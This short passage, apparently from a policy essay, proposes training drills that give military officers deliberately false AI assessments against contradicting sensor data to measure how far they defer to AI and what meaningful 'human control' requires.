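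Exercises could directly measure how much officers defer to AI. Trainers would occasionally give officers a confident but false AI assessment, together with sensor data that contradicted it, and record how many noticed and how long they took. Given NORAD's experience with test data, such drills should be kept off the live network. The results would also help a government decide what "human control" requires. For example, a rule that officers must check an assessment would achieve little if drills showed that they needed six minutes and the procedure allowed three.
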